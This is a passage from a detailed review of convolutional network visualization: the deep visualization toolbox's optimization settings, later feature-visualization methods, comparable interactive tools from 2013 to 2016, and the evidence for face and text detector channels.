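| 3 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 steps | 0 | 90 |

They demonstrate all four settings on the output unit for "gorilla". Setting 1 produces a sparse picture of the important regions, setting 2 shows fine patterns, and setting 3 shows coarse ones. They consider setting 3 the best single setting and used it for most of the pictures in the paper, but they recommend looking at all four together.

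Each setting combines exactly two of the restraints. Setting 3 uses neither kind of clipping, and its decay is extremely weak, so it is essentially gradient ascent with blur. Guerzhoy's slides summarize the whole method as taking a gradient step and blurring the image, which is close to a complete description of setting 3. The clipping operations are the more original part of the method, but most of the published pictures were made without them.

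The pictures are recognizable partly because the researchers chose settings that made them so, which limits what the pictures can prove. They report that one can nearly always guess an output unit's class from a set of its pictures, but this was their own impression. They also picked many of the published examples by hand, though the supplement includes one picture for each of the 1,376 convolutional channels, so readers can see the unimpressive ones too.

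### Why fine patterns take over

Blur matters so much because unrestrained gradient ascent strongly favours fine patterns. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that this preference begins with a difference on conv1, where the coarsest edge filters have an average activation of 90 and the finest have 5.4. The difference itself is not surprising, since photographs generally contain more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones.

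Suppose a conv2 unit uses information from both kinds of filter. If its weight for a coarse filter is 0.1, the average input from that filter is 90 × 0.1 = 9. A fine filter needs a weight of about 1.67 to have the same influence in the forward pass, since 5.4 × 1.67 is also about 9. The backward pass, however, multiplies the signal by the weights alone, so a derivative of 1 at the conv2 unit becomes 0.1 at the coarse filter and 1.67 at the fine one. The gradient step therefore changes the picture much more in the direction of fine patterns, although the network doesn't rely on them more when it classifies photographs.

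The group measured activations but only assumed that the network would need larger weights. They call the hypothesis tentative and say it needs more study. It also depends on a unit's average activation representing its whole distribution, which they say held for most of the units they examined. If the hypothesis is correct, optimized images for higher layers may show a subtler effect, with rare features appearing too often.

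*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) offers a different explanation, based on the layout of the network. Pooling and convolutions that move several pixels at a time both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The toolbox's network has such a convolution in conv1, where the filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time. Away from the border, three out of every four columns therefore lie under three filter positions, and the fourth lies under two. Because the same is true of rows, a pixel's derivative is a sum over nine, six or four positions, depending on its place in a grid that repeats every four pixels. This happens whatever the weights are. The two explanations are compatible, and Olah and his co-authors admit that they don't fully understand the patterns either.

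### Dog faces and flowers on conv5_2

The top images of channel conv5_2 are all dog faces, so the deconv panel shows traces of dog faces. But the channel also responded to the flowered blanket in the live view, and the optimized images partly show flowers too. A user who saw only the 18 top images and deconv images would call the channel a dog-face detector.

Top images can easily miss a preference like this because they are only the nine that activate the channel most, out of 1.3 million. Suppose dog faces produce activations of up to 100, and flowers up to 80. If at least nine dog photographs exceed 80, the panel will contain only dogs, even if thousands of flower photographs reach 70. The deconv panel has the same limitation because it starts from the same nine photographs.

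Optimization has a better chance of finding the flowers because it doesn't rank photographs. A run that starts from a picture that slightly resembles petals may continue in that direction, even if a dog face would eventually give a higher activation. But all nine runs may still end with dogs, and a viewer who sees a vague rosette in one of them cannot tell from the picture whether it is a flower or an accident of the optimization.

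If an optimized image seems to contain petals, the user can test whether the unit responds to flowers by holding one up to the camera and watching the activation map.

The top images can also make a unit look more specialized than it is. For conv5_151 they are all human faces, but the channel also responds to the cat and to a photograph of lions. For conv5_111 the views agree. The top images are cats, the optimized images show catlike fur and ears, and the cat's face activates the channel strongly. The label "cat" is therefore better supported than "dog" was for conv5_2, although the channel could still have a weaker preference that none of the views show.

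### Better optimized images since 2015

Yosinski and colleagues thought that much of the improvement in optimized images was still to come. Their objective resembles the logarithm of a product of two probabilities: p(y|x), the network's estimate that picture x belongs to class y, and p(x), how likely x is to occur as a picture. The four restraints are a crude, hand-designed p(x). Some of the group's optimized beetles had coherent structure across more than 100 pixels. This was evidence against a common belief among researchers that a classifier learns only what separates the classes, such as a jaguar's spots and not its four legs, and so could never produce a whole animal. The group concluded that earlier versions of p(x) might have been too weak, and that a learned one could reveal more.

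The next improvements were still designed by hand. Blur removes edges along with noise, so Tyka replaced it with an edge-preserving filter. Mordvintsev and others shifted the picture randomly by a few pixels before each step, which suppresses patterns that work only in one exact position. Olah and others optimized the strengths of waves of different frequencies instead of separate pixels, scaled so that fine waves no longer had an advantage. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the 2023 method MACO fixes the strength of every frequency at the average for the dataset and optimizes only the phase, which determines where the waves lie. This keeps fine stripes from becoming stronger than they are in an average photograph.

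A clean picture can still mislead if it shows only one of the things a unit responds to. In 2016, three of the toolbox's developers addressed this in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* by starting the optimization from varied photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes that approach as having limited success and instead adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between the pictures. For one unit, ordinary optimization produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some of the more varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it included a spoon of a similar colour and texture. The extra term can also introduce unrelated details because it forces the pictures to differ.

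Also in 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used a learned p(x). They optimized the input of a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images, so that every result would look fairly natural. The pictures improved greatly, but it became unclear which details came from the unit and which from the generator. For example, if a generator can hardly draw a face without a nose, a nose in the picture is weak evidence that the unit responds to noses.

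*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) avoids the generator by no longer maximizing the unit's activation. It collects real reference images for a unit and adjusts the synthetic picture until the activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those for the references. A picture with 30 copies of an eye no longer scores well, since real photographs don't activate an eye channel in 30 places. For classes of the network ResNet-50, a separate image-recognition model identified the intended class in 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. However, the references for a hidden unit are its top patches. For a channel like conv5_2, these would probably all be dogs, so VITAL would bring back the gap that optimization had helped to fill. It is also no faster than its predecessors. A picture for a hidden unit takes two to three minutes, so nine pictures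 for every hidden unit in the toolbox's network would take four to six months on one machine.

Most newer methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until the image generated from it activates the chosen units. *LINE* (2026) has a language model propose concepts and requires only a measure of how strongly each resulting image activates the unit. Because it doesn't follow a gradient, it avoids the noise gradients produce, but it does badly when the feature is hard to put into words. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies gradient ascent to features inside diffusion models themselves.

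Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to maximization on statistical grounds. The highest point of a distribution can be very untypical of it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nobody will ever see it. Instead of the best picture, they draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

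where s(x) is the activation, p(x) comes from a diffusion model, and β determines how strongly the activation counts. They add a push towards higher activation to each denoising step. The method targets features that an auxiliary network extracts from combinations of units, not single channels. Four people who didn't know which method had made which pictures rated the results for 100 features from 1 to 4 for how clearly they conveyed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. The researchers acknowledge that it is slower than optimization, and that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network does use.

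The newest method, Vis-Lens, does without step-by-step optimization for each picture. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, train a small network to arrange compact codes for photographs so that those with high activations gather around one point and those with low activations around another. To make a new picture, they take a photograph's code z and move it towards the high point μ,

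z′ = α μ + (1 − α) z

and a diffusion model turns the result into an image. Most of their tests concern activity in regions of the human brain. The tests on artificial networks include a unit that responds to insects on green plants, for which the generated images fit the top images well, and a unit in a newer type of network, for which the images raise the activation but the common theme remains unclear. Zhao and colleagues also warn that biases in the diffusion model and in the network that encodes the photographs may carry over into the pictures.

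## Other interactive tools of 2013 to 2016

Researchers had built programs for watching a neural network at work long before the toolbox. LeNet, a 1998 network for reading handwritten digits, came with an interactive display of the transformed input and the prediction. Bruckner, Rosen and Sparks write in *deepViz* that this display gave compelling evidence that the network still recognizes moved or distorted digits, but that it didn't help anyone design a network. The Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, from the 1990s, drew networks as nodes and connecting lines, both coloured by their values. Harley (2015) describes it in *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* as a tool for researchers that took some expertise to use. Neural Java (2000) was a set of web exercises for students. The user chose the design of a small network, trained it, drew digits with the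 cursor and saw how the network classified them, but never saw the network itself.

### deepViz and the course of training

Bruckner and colleagues at Berkeley built deepViz for people who design convolutional networks, which they have to do largely by trial and error. The paper is undated but cites a web page accessed on 11 December 2013. The network in deepViz has three layers and sorts the 32×32-pixel colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck.

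The program saves several complete copies of the network during training, whereas the toolbox shows only the finished network. The user can move through the copies with a slider or play them as an animation, and watch the first-layer filters develop into edge detectors. The software that draws the filters scales each picture separately, so the animation hides any overall growth in the weights. The developers noticed this and planned to use one scale for all the copies.

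To see activations, the user searches the dataset for a term such as "plane" and selects a photograph. The program runs it through the current snapshot and shows each layer's output and the predicted classes. The photographs come only from the dataset, so the user can't, for example, cover the plane's wing and see which activations fall.

deepViz is better suited to studying errors. Its confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, and every cell shows how many images fall into that combination. Pointing at a cell brings up examples. If most of the misclassified birds turn out to be dark pictures, the user might decide to even out the brightness before training again. The toolbox can't show this kind of pattern, because it follows one picture at a time and doesn't know the correct label.

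Another view sorts the images into 30 clusters by their ten output values and shows the 20 images closest to each cluster's centre. Bruckner and colleagues hoped that it would reveal subclasses, such as planes seen in profile and head-on. They admit that it wasn't very interesting for their network, and suspect that the activations varied too much in scale between images. The choice of layer may also have contributed, because the ten outputs indicate how strongly an image resembles each class, and planes seen from different sides can score equally as "airplane". They considered clustering a layer of 64 units instead. They also planned to add each filter's top images and some form of deconvolution, both of which the toolbox later had.

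### ConvNetJS, a network in a browser tab

Installing the software was an obstacle for many users of such tools. Karpathy's *ConvNetJS*, a JavaScript library that Harley dates to 2014, lets users train networks in a web browser without installing software or needing a graphics card. Karpathy wrote it as a PhD student at Stanford, and its website includes several demonstrations.

*ConvNetJS MNIST demo* trains a network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images. The network trains on a random 24×24 section of each image, and its predictions are averaged over four such sections. Karpathy reports that a forward and backward pass takes about 5 milliseconds on his machine, or 12,000 images a minute, and expects around 99% accuracy within a few minutes. *ConvNetJS CIFAR-10 demo* trains a network to classify the photographs that deepViz uses, which takes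 longer.

Users can change the learning rate and other training settings in text fields, and the page displays each layer's activations for example images. Harley criticizes the display for listing the layers one after another without showing how they connect, and for not letting users draw their own digits. A user who suspects that a filter responds to the loop of a 6 has to wait for suitable examples and can't test the idea by erasing half the loop.

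### Harley's drawing pad

Adam Harley, of Ryerson University in Toronto, wanted students to see an entire working network and experiment with its input. His program also runs in a browser. The user draws a digit on a pad in the corner, and the program shows the network as a three-dimensional stack of layers. Each neuron is a node whose colour and brightness show its activation.

The convolutional network has an input layer of 1,024 nodes, one per pixel, followed by six 5×5 filters and then 16 more 5×5 filters, with max pooling after each set. The last three layers are fully connected and have 120, 100 and 10 neurons. Harley trained this network on MNIST plus shifted, rotated and skewed copies of the digits, and it classifies 99% of the digits correctly. He also trained a fully connected network, which reaches about 96%. A student can draw the same digit in the middle of the pad and then near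 the edge to compare how well the two networks recognize it in each position.

Drawing all the connections at once would produce a solid mass of lines. The first convolutional layer alone would need 117,600, because it has 6×28×28 = 4,704 neurons with 25 incoming connections each. Harley therefore displays the lines leading to a neuron only when the user points at it. Clicking the neuron opens a panel with its numerical input, its output and the calculation that connects them. For a convolutional neuron, the panel also shows the filter and the patch of the image that it covers. The toolbox displays the result of such a calculation without the steps. Harley could show more because his network has only about 6,500 neurons, counting every position of every channel, while AlexNet has 650,000.

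The pad has an eraser, which encourages users to make small changes. If a user gradually turns a 1 into a 2, the output for "1" weakens while the output for "2" grows. The pad has more pixels than the network accepts, so the program first has to shrink the picture, as the toolbox does. Harley left this step visible so that students could learn from it too.

He judged the program's speed against three approximate limits from research on how people perceive delays. Feedback feels continuous if it takes at most 0.1 seconds and immediate if it takes at most one second, and after 10 seconds users may switch to another task. On a desktop computer with a modern processor, the program took 36 milliseconds on average to process a change to the drawing, which is within the limit for continuous feedback. On an iPad 2 it took about 250 milliseconds, which still counts as immediate. On both devices, the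 program ran at 60 frames a second while the user moved the view.

Yosinski and colleagues did not publish a response time for the toolbox. Caffe's reference network processed almost 20 images a second on a 2014 laptop, or slightly more than 50 milliseconds per forward pass. The live activations could therefore have met the 0.1-second limit if drawing them on the screen was quick, but a backward trace takes extra time.

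Harley also watched people use early versions. One had a "Go" button that users had to press before the network would process their drawing. He intended it to give people time to finish a detailed drawing, but they didn't immediately know what the button was for and were confused when the network didn't react to a finished digit. He removed it, and the pad now sends the drawing to the network after every stroke. He also changed the background, because many nodes were hard to see against a solid colour from the same palette.

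This testing improved the interface but did not measure whether anyone understood networks better afterwards. Harley writes that a thorough evaluation would ideally be a randomized controlled trial with two groups of machine learning students, but leaves this for future work. A German website for school computer science hosts a copy of Harley's demonstration, which suggests that some teachers considered it useful.

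### mNeuron and comparisons between networks

The images in the toolbox's stored panels come from one network, so they can't show whether another network would have learned similar units. mNeuron, a Matlab plugin, is better for this question. Wei, Zhou and two colleagues at MIT did not date *mNeuron*, but they released a related paper in 2015. The plugin has no live view. The user chooses a unit, and the program computes an optimized image with a modified version of Mahendran and Vedaldi's method for reconstructing pictures from a layer's activations. It supports Caffe and MatConvNet.

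The group made images for units on conv4 and conv5 of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, a dataset of scenes. They also took four image patches, showing a dog, fire, a clock and a wheel, and looked for the units that each patch activated most in AlexNet, VGG-16, Network in Network and GoogLeNet, using layers at roughly the same depth, just before the fully connected ones. The comparison shows how the networks' responses to similar content differ in appearance, but not how common dog units are, because some unit in every network has to respond to the dog patch more strongly than the other units do, even if that unit responds more strongly to other things.

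mNeuron can optimize several units at once as well. It clusters the responses of a fully connected layer to the training images of one class, finds the most active units in each cluster, and makes an image that raises their total activation. A class can thus have several images, one for each common pattern of activity. This may work better than the toolbox's approach of optimizing units one at a time if the network represents variations within a class by combinations of units.

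In another demonstration, the program records which rectifiers are on for a particular photograph and keeps the same ones on while it optimizes an image for the photograph's class. More of the photograph reappears as the record covers more layers, from fc7 alone down to conv5. As with the pooling switches in deconvolution, the result is partly a reconstruction of the photograph, so it isn't a general picture of the class.

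### CNNVis and clusters of units

Displaying every unit separately becomes impractical for networks with dozens of layers, and it leaves out the connections between units. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) make this criticism of earlier visualization methods, including those of Yosinski's group, in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They add that grids of pictures don't show what role a unit plays for different classes. They developed their tool, CNNVis, over twelve months at Tsinghua University with six deep learning researchers, three of whom co-authored the paper.

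The user loads a trained network and its training images. For each unit n, the program calculates the average activation over the N images s₁, s₂, … of a class c:

a_n(c) = (1/N) Σ_i a_n(s_i)

With ten classes, each unit has ten averages, and the program puts units with similar averages into the same cluster. This assumes that such units have similar roles, which may not be true. A unit for wheels and a unit for headlights might both have high averages for automobiles and trucks and low averages for everything else, so the program would put them in the same cluster although they detect different things. Users can correct the clusters by hand. One researcher found a unit for a patch of colour among units for stripes and dragged it to a more suitable cluster.

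CNNVis draws each cluster as a rectangle filled with image patches that strongly activate its units. Patches are larger for more important units, such as those with a higher average activation or a larger contribution to the result. Curves between the rectangles show the weights that connect clusters. The program averages positive and negative weights separately, because weights of 0.5 and −0.5 would otherwise average to zero and hide the connection.

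The developers describe a case in which this display helped repair a network. One of the researchers had changed the output function and the loss function of a CIFAR-10 network with ten convolutional layers, and training had stalled. He saw in CNNVis that most weights were negative and many were hardly changing, and that the share of units with zero activation for every class grew from the lower layers to the higher ones.

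This suggested the cause. A rectifier never outputs a negative number, so when the next layer multiplies its outputs by mostly negative weights, most of the totals are negative and the next rectifier turns them into zeros. A unit that outputs only zeros gets no updates to its weights, so it keeps outputting zeros. The researcher added batch normalization, which rescales the totals before they reach the rectifier, and the network then trained to an error of 9.43%. The original network had an error of 11.33% without batch normalization, so the improvement over it isn't evidence for the value of CNNVis.

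*Interactive Demo* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case. Another researcher noticed units that never became active and replaced the rectifier with a "leaky" version, which passes on a small part of a negative input. With the best setting, the average error over five runs fell from 11.45% to 10.07%, but training failed with the two leakiest settings.

These cases are more concrete than anything Harley or the toolbox's developers reported, because what people saw led to changes with measurable effects. But no comparable group of researchers worked on the same problems without CNNVis. A short script that counts inactive units would also have found the fault, if someone had thought to write one. The researcher with the stuck network had spent a long time printing debugging information before he gave up, which suggests that the hard part was knowing what to look for.

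CNNVis works with saved snapshots, and all six researchers asked for a version that follows training continuously. *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey, uses CNNVis as a representative example of its kind.

### Testing the claims of novelty

In the table below, a tool has live activations if it recalculates them while the user watches.

| Tool | Year | Input | Network | Live activations | Backward trace | Optimized images | Intended user |
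|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepViz | about 2013 | Dataset images | Three layers, CIFAR-10 | For a selected image | No | No | Network designers |
| ConvNetJS | 2014 | Dataset images | Small networks, trained in the browser | Yes | No | No | Anyone with a browser |
| The toolbox | 2015 | Webcam or image files | AlexNet type; other Caffe networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, stored | Newcomers and experts |
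| Harley's visualization | 2015 | Drawn digits | Two small digit networks | Yes | No | No | Students |
| mNeuron | about 2015 | Trained network, sometimes with images | AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and others | No | No | Yes, on request | Matlab users |
| CNNVis | 2016 | Trained network and its training images | Caffe networks | No | No | No | Experts |

Harley calls his visualization the first to show accurately and interactively the structure, scale and inner workings of a convolutional network for a practical vision problem. He describes earlier work as limited to simpler designs, smaller problems or static pictures. His claim is too broad, because deepViz was interactive and used photographs, which are harder to classify than digits, and the toolbox displayed a far larger network. Harley cites neither. His references show that he looked up ConvNetJS in November 2014, so he may have surveyed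 the field before the toolbox existed, but deepViz was already about a year old. He has a better case for his narrower claim that a diagram of nodes and connections was new for convolutional networks. No other tool in the table draws individual neurons with their connections and lets the user check the arithmetic of each one.

Yosinski and colleagues make the more modest claim that several complementary views promote a better understanding of a unit than any one alone. They don't say that the toolbox was the first of its kind, although they don't cite deepViz or ConvNetJS either (they do thank Karpathy for helpful discussions). The toolbox is the only program in the table that combines live activations, backward traces and optimized images, and the only one that accepts a live scene. Most of these parts already existed separately, but having them together let a user form a guess from an optimized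 image and test it in front of the camera a few seconds later, without changing programs.

The table can't show whether this leads to a better understanding. The flowers on conv5_2 are a good example in its favour, but the developers chose that example themselves. They also judged their optimized images to be the most interpretable yet for large networks, but mNeuron produced competing images for the same type of network at about the same time.

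## What users reported: detectors for faces and text without labels

The developers were the toolbox's first users, and their 2015 paper reports two findings that surprised them. Some channels in the convolutional layers responded to recognizable things that have no ImageNet label, such as faces and text. The last layers were also far less steady than the developers had expected. Both findings come from people watching a screen, so the strength of the evidence depends on what they held up to the camera and what they later published.

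### The face channel

The best-documented example is conv5_151, the face channel that also responded to a cat and to lions. Yosinski and colleagues report that it still responds to faces despite changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings.

The network's design explains this steadiness when a face moves sideways, because the same filter is applied at every position, but not when the face changes size. Faces 40 and 120 pixels wide both fit in the 163-pixel receptive field of a conv5 cell, but their eyes and outlines fall in different places within it. Nothing in the design makes one filter respond to both, so if conv5_151 does, it learned this in training.

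The group published activation maps for a few scenes, without activation values or a list of failures. The maps are good evidence that many kinds of face activate the channel, but weaker evidence that only faces do, because someone who moves their own face around doesn't learn what else would activate it. A fair test also needs things that partly resemble a face, such as a clock or a bare arm, and the group doesn't report trying any.

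Aaron Bornstein's Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a demonstration video in which Yosinski, at his webcam, selects a neuron that "seems to respond to faces" and says that darker eyes and rosier lips would activate it even more. He was presumably reading the backward trace, in which a negative derivative at the eyes means that darker pixels would raise the activation. The effect of rosier lips is evidence that the neuron detects faces, but the effect of darker eyes is weaker evidence, because a channel for round things with two dark spots would also respond more strongly if the spots were darker.

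Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds models with human-readable rules, objects in the same article that a complex model allows many explanations and people may pick the one they want. Testing with the webcam only partly addresses this objection, because the user has to think of a rival explanation before testing it.

### Text, flowers, fruit, shoulders and wheels

The paper gives less evidence for the other detectors. Its text identifies only three channels by number: conv5_151, the cat channel conv5_111, and conv5_2, which responds to dog faces and flowers. The group reports detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces on conv4 and conv5, and considers the live view and the optimized images most convincing together. They found shoulder detectors on conv5 by moving around in front of the camera, and recognized parts including wheels, eyes, handles and bottles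 in the optimized images.

Detectors for faces and text are more surprising than those for fruit or wheels because no ImageNet class is named after faces or text. ImageNet does have classes for car wheels and several fruits, including bananas and lemons. A network that must tell a lemon from an orange has an obvious reason to detect fruit.

Naming a unit involves guessing which part of the scene it responds to. A supposed shoulder detector might respond to the neck or collar, since these nearly always appear with shoulders and move with them. A supposed text detector might respond to any dense rows of dark strokes. To check, a user could hold up a barcode or a striped shirt next to a printed page.

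Yosinski and colleagues say that not all features correspond to natural parts, and that the network may divide up the world differently from people. They don't say how many features correspond to natural parts. From the examples alone, we can't tell whether a tenth or nine tenths of conv5's 256 channels have a clear meaning.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) mention in *Convergent Learning* that the toolbox and deconvolution had also revealed neurons with several functions, such as detectors that respond to both wheels and faces. Someone who saw such a channel only with a person in front of the camera would have counted it as another face detector. Three of the toolbox's developers worked on *Convergent Learning*, a follow-up about separately trained networks, later the same year.

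To measure how selectively an unlabelled "airplane" unit in a scene-recognition network responds to airplanes, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) plots the unit's peak activation on 1,000 random photographs of airplanes and 1,000 of other things, so readers can see how much the two groups overlap.

### Why a classifier would learn to detect faces

According to Yosinski and colleagues, the network learns to identify faces and text simply because they provide useful partial information for choosing a class later. They don't work through an example, but one is easy to construct.

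ImageNet's classes include "bow tie" and "ringlet", a brown butterfly. Both can appear as a small dark shape with two lobes. Suppose a channel for this shape adds 4 points to both scores, and everything else is equal. The softmax then gives each class 50%. Suppose a face channel also has an activation of 10, and each unit of that activation, after fc6 and fc7, adds 0.2 to the "bow tie" score and subtracts 0.1 from the "ringlet" score. The scores now differ by 3 points, so "bow tie" is e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as "ringlet", or about 95%.

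The same numbers can be used to show how such a channel could develop. Early in training, a filter might respond only slightly more to faces than to other things, while the network still gives both classes 50%. On a photograph of a bow tie, the error falls at a rate of 0.5 for each point added to the "bow tie" score and each point taken from the "ringlet" score. Raising the filter's activation by 1 would therefore reduce the error by about 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so training adjusts the filter's weights to make it respond more strongly to the part of the photograph it covers, which is often a face. On a photograph of a ringlet, the sign is reversed, so training makes the filter respond less to leaves and wings. After many photographs from many classes, the filter may respond mainly to faces, even though none of the labels was for faces.

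This explanation is reasonable, but the group inferred it without testing it. They could have switched off conv5_151 and checked which classes the network recognized less accurately. Alternatively, the filter may have learned to detect animal faces, which would directly help with ImageNet's many animal classes, and respond to human faces as a by-product. All nine top images for conv5_151 show humans, which counts against this alternative but doesn't rule it out.

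An earlier experiment complicates the explanation further. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus found a text feature on the third layer of an ImageNet network. They also moved a grey square across three photographs and recorded how the activations and class probabilities changed. In one photograph, the strongest channel on the fifth layer responded to the text on a car, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In another, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the dog. In the third, which showed a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face and the classifier also depended on it most. When the square covered the face, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball".

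So a channel can be the most active on its layer and still matter little to the decision about that picture. This doesn't contradict Yosinski's group, because text may help identify other classes, such as book jackets. But a bright tile in the live window is poor evidence that the network is using what the channel detects.

### Why "surprisingly local" was news

The developers had expected a more distributed code, in which a concept is a pattern over many units. They call the representations on some layers "surprisingly local", but "somewhat local" in the discussion at the end of the paper.

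Their surprise was understandable, because in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that most of the information about meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units. According to *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017), their reason was that searching for meaningful features doesn't necessarily give more meaningful pictures than searching for any features at all. Suppose we rank photographs by 0.6 times unit A's activation plus 0.8 times unit B's, and the top nine share a theme as clearly as the top nine for A alone. Then A has no special status, and the theme in its pictures tells us little about how the network stores concepts. The toolbox's developers didn't compare their channels with such mixtures.

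Doubts about single units lasted for years. Neuroscientists call a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother a "grandmother neuron." David Bau of MIT told MIT News (2017) that networks seemed to be trying to approximate such neurons, and added that most people didn't believe the structure was that simple.

A network can also be partly local. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) measures how many fc7 units are needed to recognize each of 20 object classes, using a network trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on those classes. For 18 of the 20, a single unit was enough to reach half of the full layer's performance. Reaching 90% took between 2 and 40 units, depending on the class. A researcher looking for grandmother neurons in this layer could find one for almost every class, but would miss much of the network's information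 about that class. These classes had labels, however, so the result doesn't carry over directly to faces and text.

Yosinski and colleagues suggested that the local channels could be useful in transfer learning, where engineers keep the lower layers of a trained network and train new layers on top for another task. If conv4 and conv5 already have channels for wheels and faces, a new unit may need only a few of them, so favouring sparse connections, with most weights at zero, could help.

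A new unit for cyclists that takes its input from conv5 after pooling has 9,216 weights if it is connected to every value there, which is a lot to learn from a few hundred photographs. If it needs only the channels for wheels, faces and shoulders, 3 × 36 = 108 weights are enough. One way to encourage this is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, λ Σ|w|, to the error during training. A weight then stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

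The group did not test this in the paper. Li and colleagues later used the same penalty to predict each unit in one network from the units on the same layer of another. A good prediction required an average of 4.7 units on conv1 and 2.5 on conv2. They concluded that these two layers use a mixture of local and slightly distributed codes. On conv3 to conv5 the predictions were poor even without a penalty, for reasons they didn't fully understand. The evidence for a sparse code is therefore strongest on conv1 and conv2, where nobody had reported face or text detectors. It remains unclear whether conv4 and conv5, the layers the suggestion was meant to apply to, use such a code.

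### An output that won't stay still

The second surprise was how much the last layers changed when the scene in front of the webcam did not. When Yosinski's group loaded photographs from Flickr or Google Images, the network often gave the correct class a probability near 1. A typical webcam view of a person showed none of the 1,000 classes, so the developers expected low probabilities that would stay the same as long as the scene did. The probabilities were low, but camera noise was often enough to change them. The noise also affected fc6 and fc7 more than conv5.

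The softmax can account for part of this. If a class's score rises by 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of 1.65. A class at 99% then goes to 99.4%, which nobody would notice, but a class at 5% goes to 8%, which changes the ranking on the screen if several others are also near 5%.

But fc6 and fc7 come before the softmax, so they must vary for another reason. The display may exaggerate the contrast with conv5. A conv5 tile has 169 cells, and a viewer will call it stable if a bright patch stays in the same corner, even if every cell varies by a few percent. An fc7 unit is a single cell, so it has no spatial pattern for the viewer to recognize. Recording 100 frames of a still scene and comparing each unit's variation with its average would separate the display's effect from real differences between the layers, but the group published no such measurement.

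Results on ordinary photographs seem to show the opposite. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, rotated and enlarged five photographs by small amounts. The first layer's activations changed dramatically and the seventh's much less, and the class probabilities were stable under shifts and changes of size. These photographs showed objects the network had learned to classify and the webcam scenes did not, so the upper layers may be steady only when the image contains a familiar object. The comparison is loose because Zeiler and Fergus used geometric changes instead of noise and compared the seventh layer with the first, not with conv5.

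The unsteadiness may also have influenced which detectors people found. Users can notice that a channel follows a face much more easily when its map is steady, so the lack of reported face or text detectors on fc6 and fc7 could be partly because those layers are hard to watch.

### Face units in other networks

All of the toolbox's examples come from one trained network, and another might have learned different channels. Li and colleagues trained four networks of almost the same design from different random starting weights, then compared their units' activations on the ImageNet validation images. For 75% of the conv5 units and 92% of the conv4 units in one network, no unit in a second network had a correlation above 0.5. An exact counterpart of conv5_151 may therefore be rare, but other networks could still have face channels. For example, one network might have a channel for human faces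 and another a channel for both people and cats, and the two channels' activations would often differ.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) found earlier evidence of a face unit in a very different network, which they trained without labels in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion parameters to reconstruct the frames from a sparse set of features. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

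They then tested every neuron on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, classified an image as a face if the neuron's activation was above the threshold, and kept the best accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% |
| Best neuron after training without faces | 72.5% |
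| Best of 100,000 simple linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best neuron after normal training | 81.7% |

The best neuron made about half as many mistakes as always answering "no face" would, but it was still wrong on almost 6,800 images. The researchers chose the neuron and the threshold on the same images they used for the final score, which makes the result slightly optimistic. They used only ten faces to test whether the response persisted when size and position changed. In the same network they found a neuron for cat faces and one for human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%.

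Even so, this is stronger evidence than the toolbox's developers offered for conv5_151, because readers can see how often the neuron fails. Le's group also retrained the network after removing every image in which a standard face detector found a face. The best neuron then did no better than a simple filter, so the face neuron depended on the faces in the data. The original network learned its face neuron without any classes to choose between, which means usefulness for classification isn't the only possible reason for a face unit.

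In *Peeking inside Convnets*, Audun Øygard (2016) found no detailed faces in the optimized images he made for the 512 units on conv5 of VGG-S, another network with five convolutional layers. He made the images using gradient ascent with a blur that gradually narrowed, and could make out collars, shoulders, trees and brass instruments in them. In the picture for a collar unit, the face above the collar was a flesh-coloured blob. He thought this might be an artifact of the method, or that the network had not needed the details or had lacked the capacity to learn them.

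His observation is compatible with the one made using the toolbox. A unit that detects collars depends little on the details of a face, and a unit that detects faces can respond to them reliably while ignoring most of what distinguishes one face from another. This can't be seen in the top images, because they are photographs and contain every detail whether or not the unit depends on it.

Øygard also counted around 50 units related to dogs and found only one clearly for cats. The dog units made up about 10% of the layer, close to the proportion of ImageNet classes that are dog breeds (118 of 1,000). This fits the idea that training produces units that help distinguish the classes, but the count depends on one person's reading of synthetic images, some of which he couldn't interpret at all.

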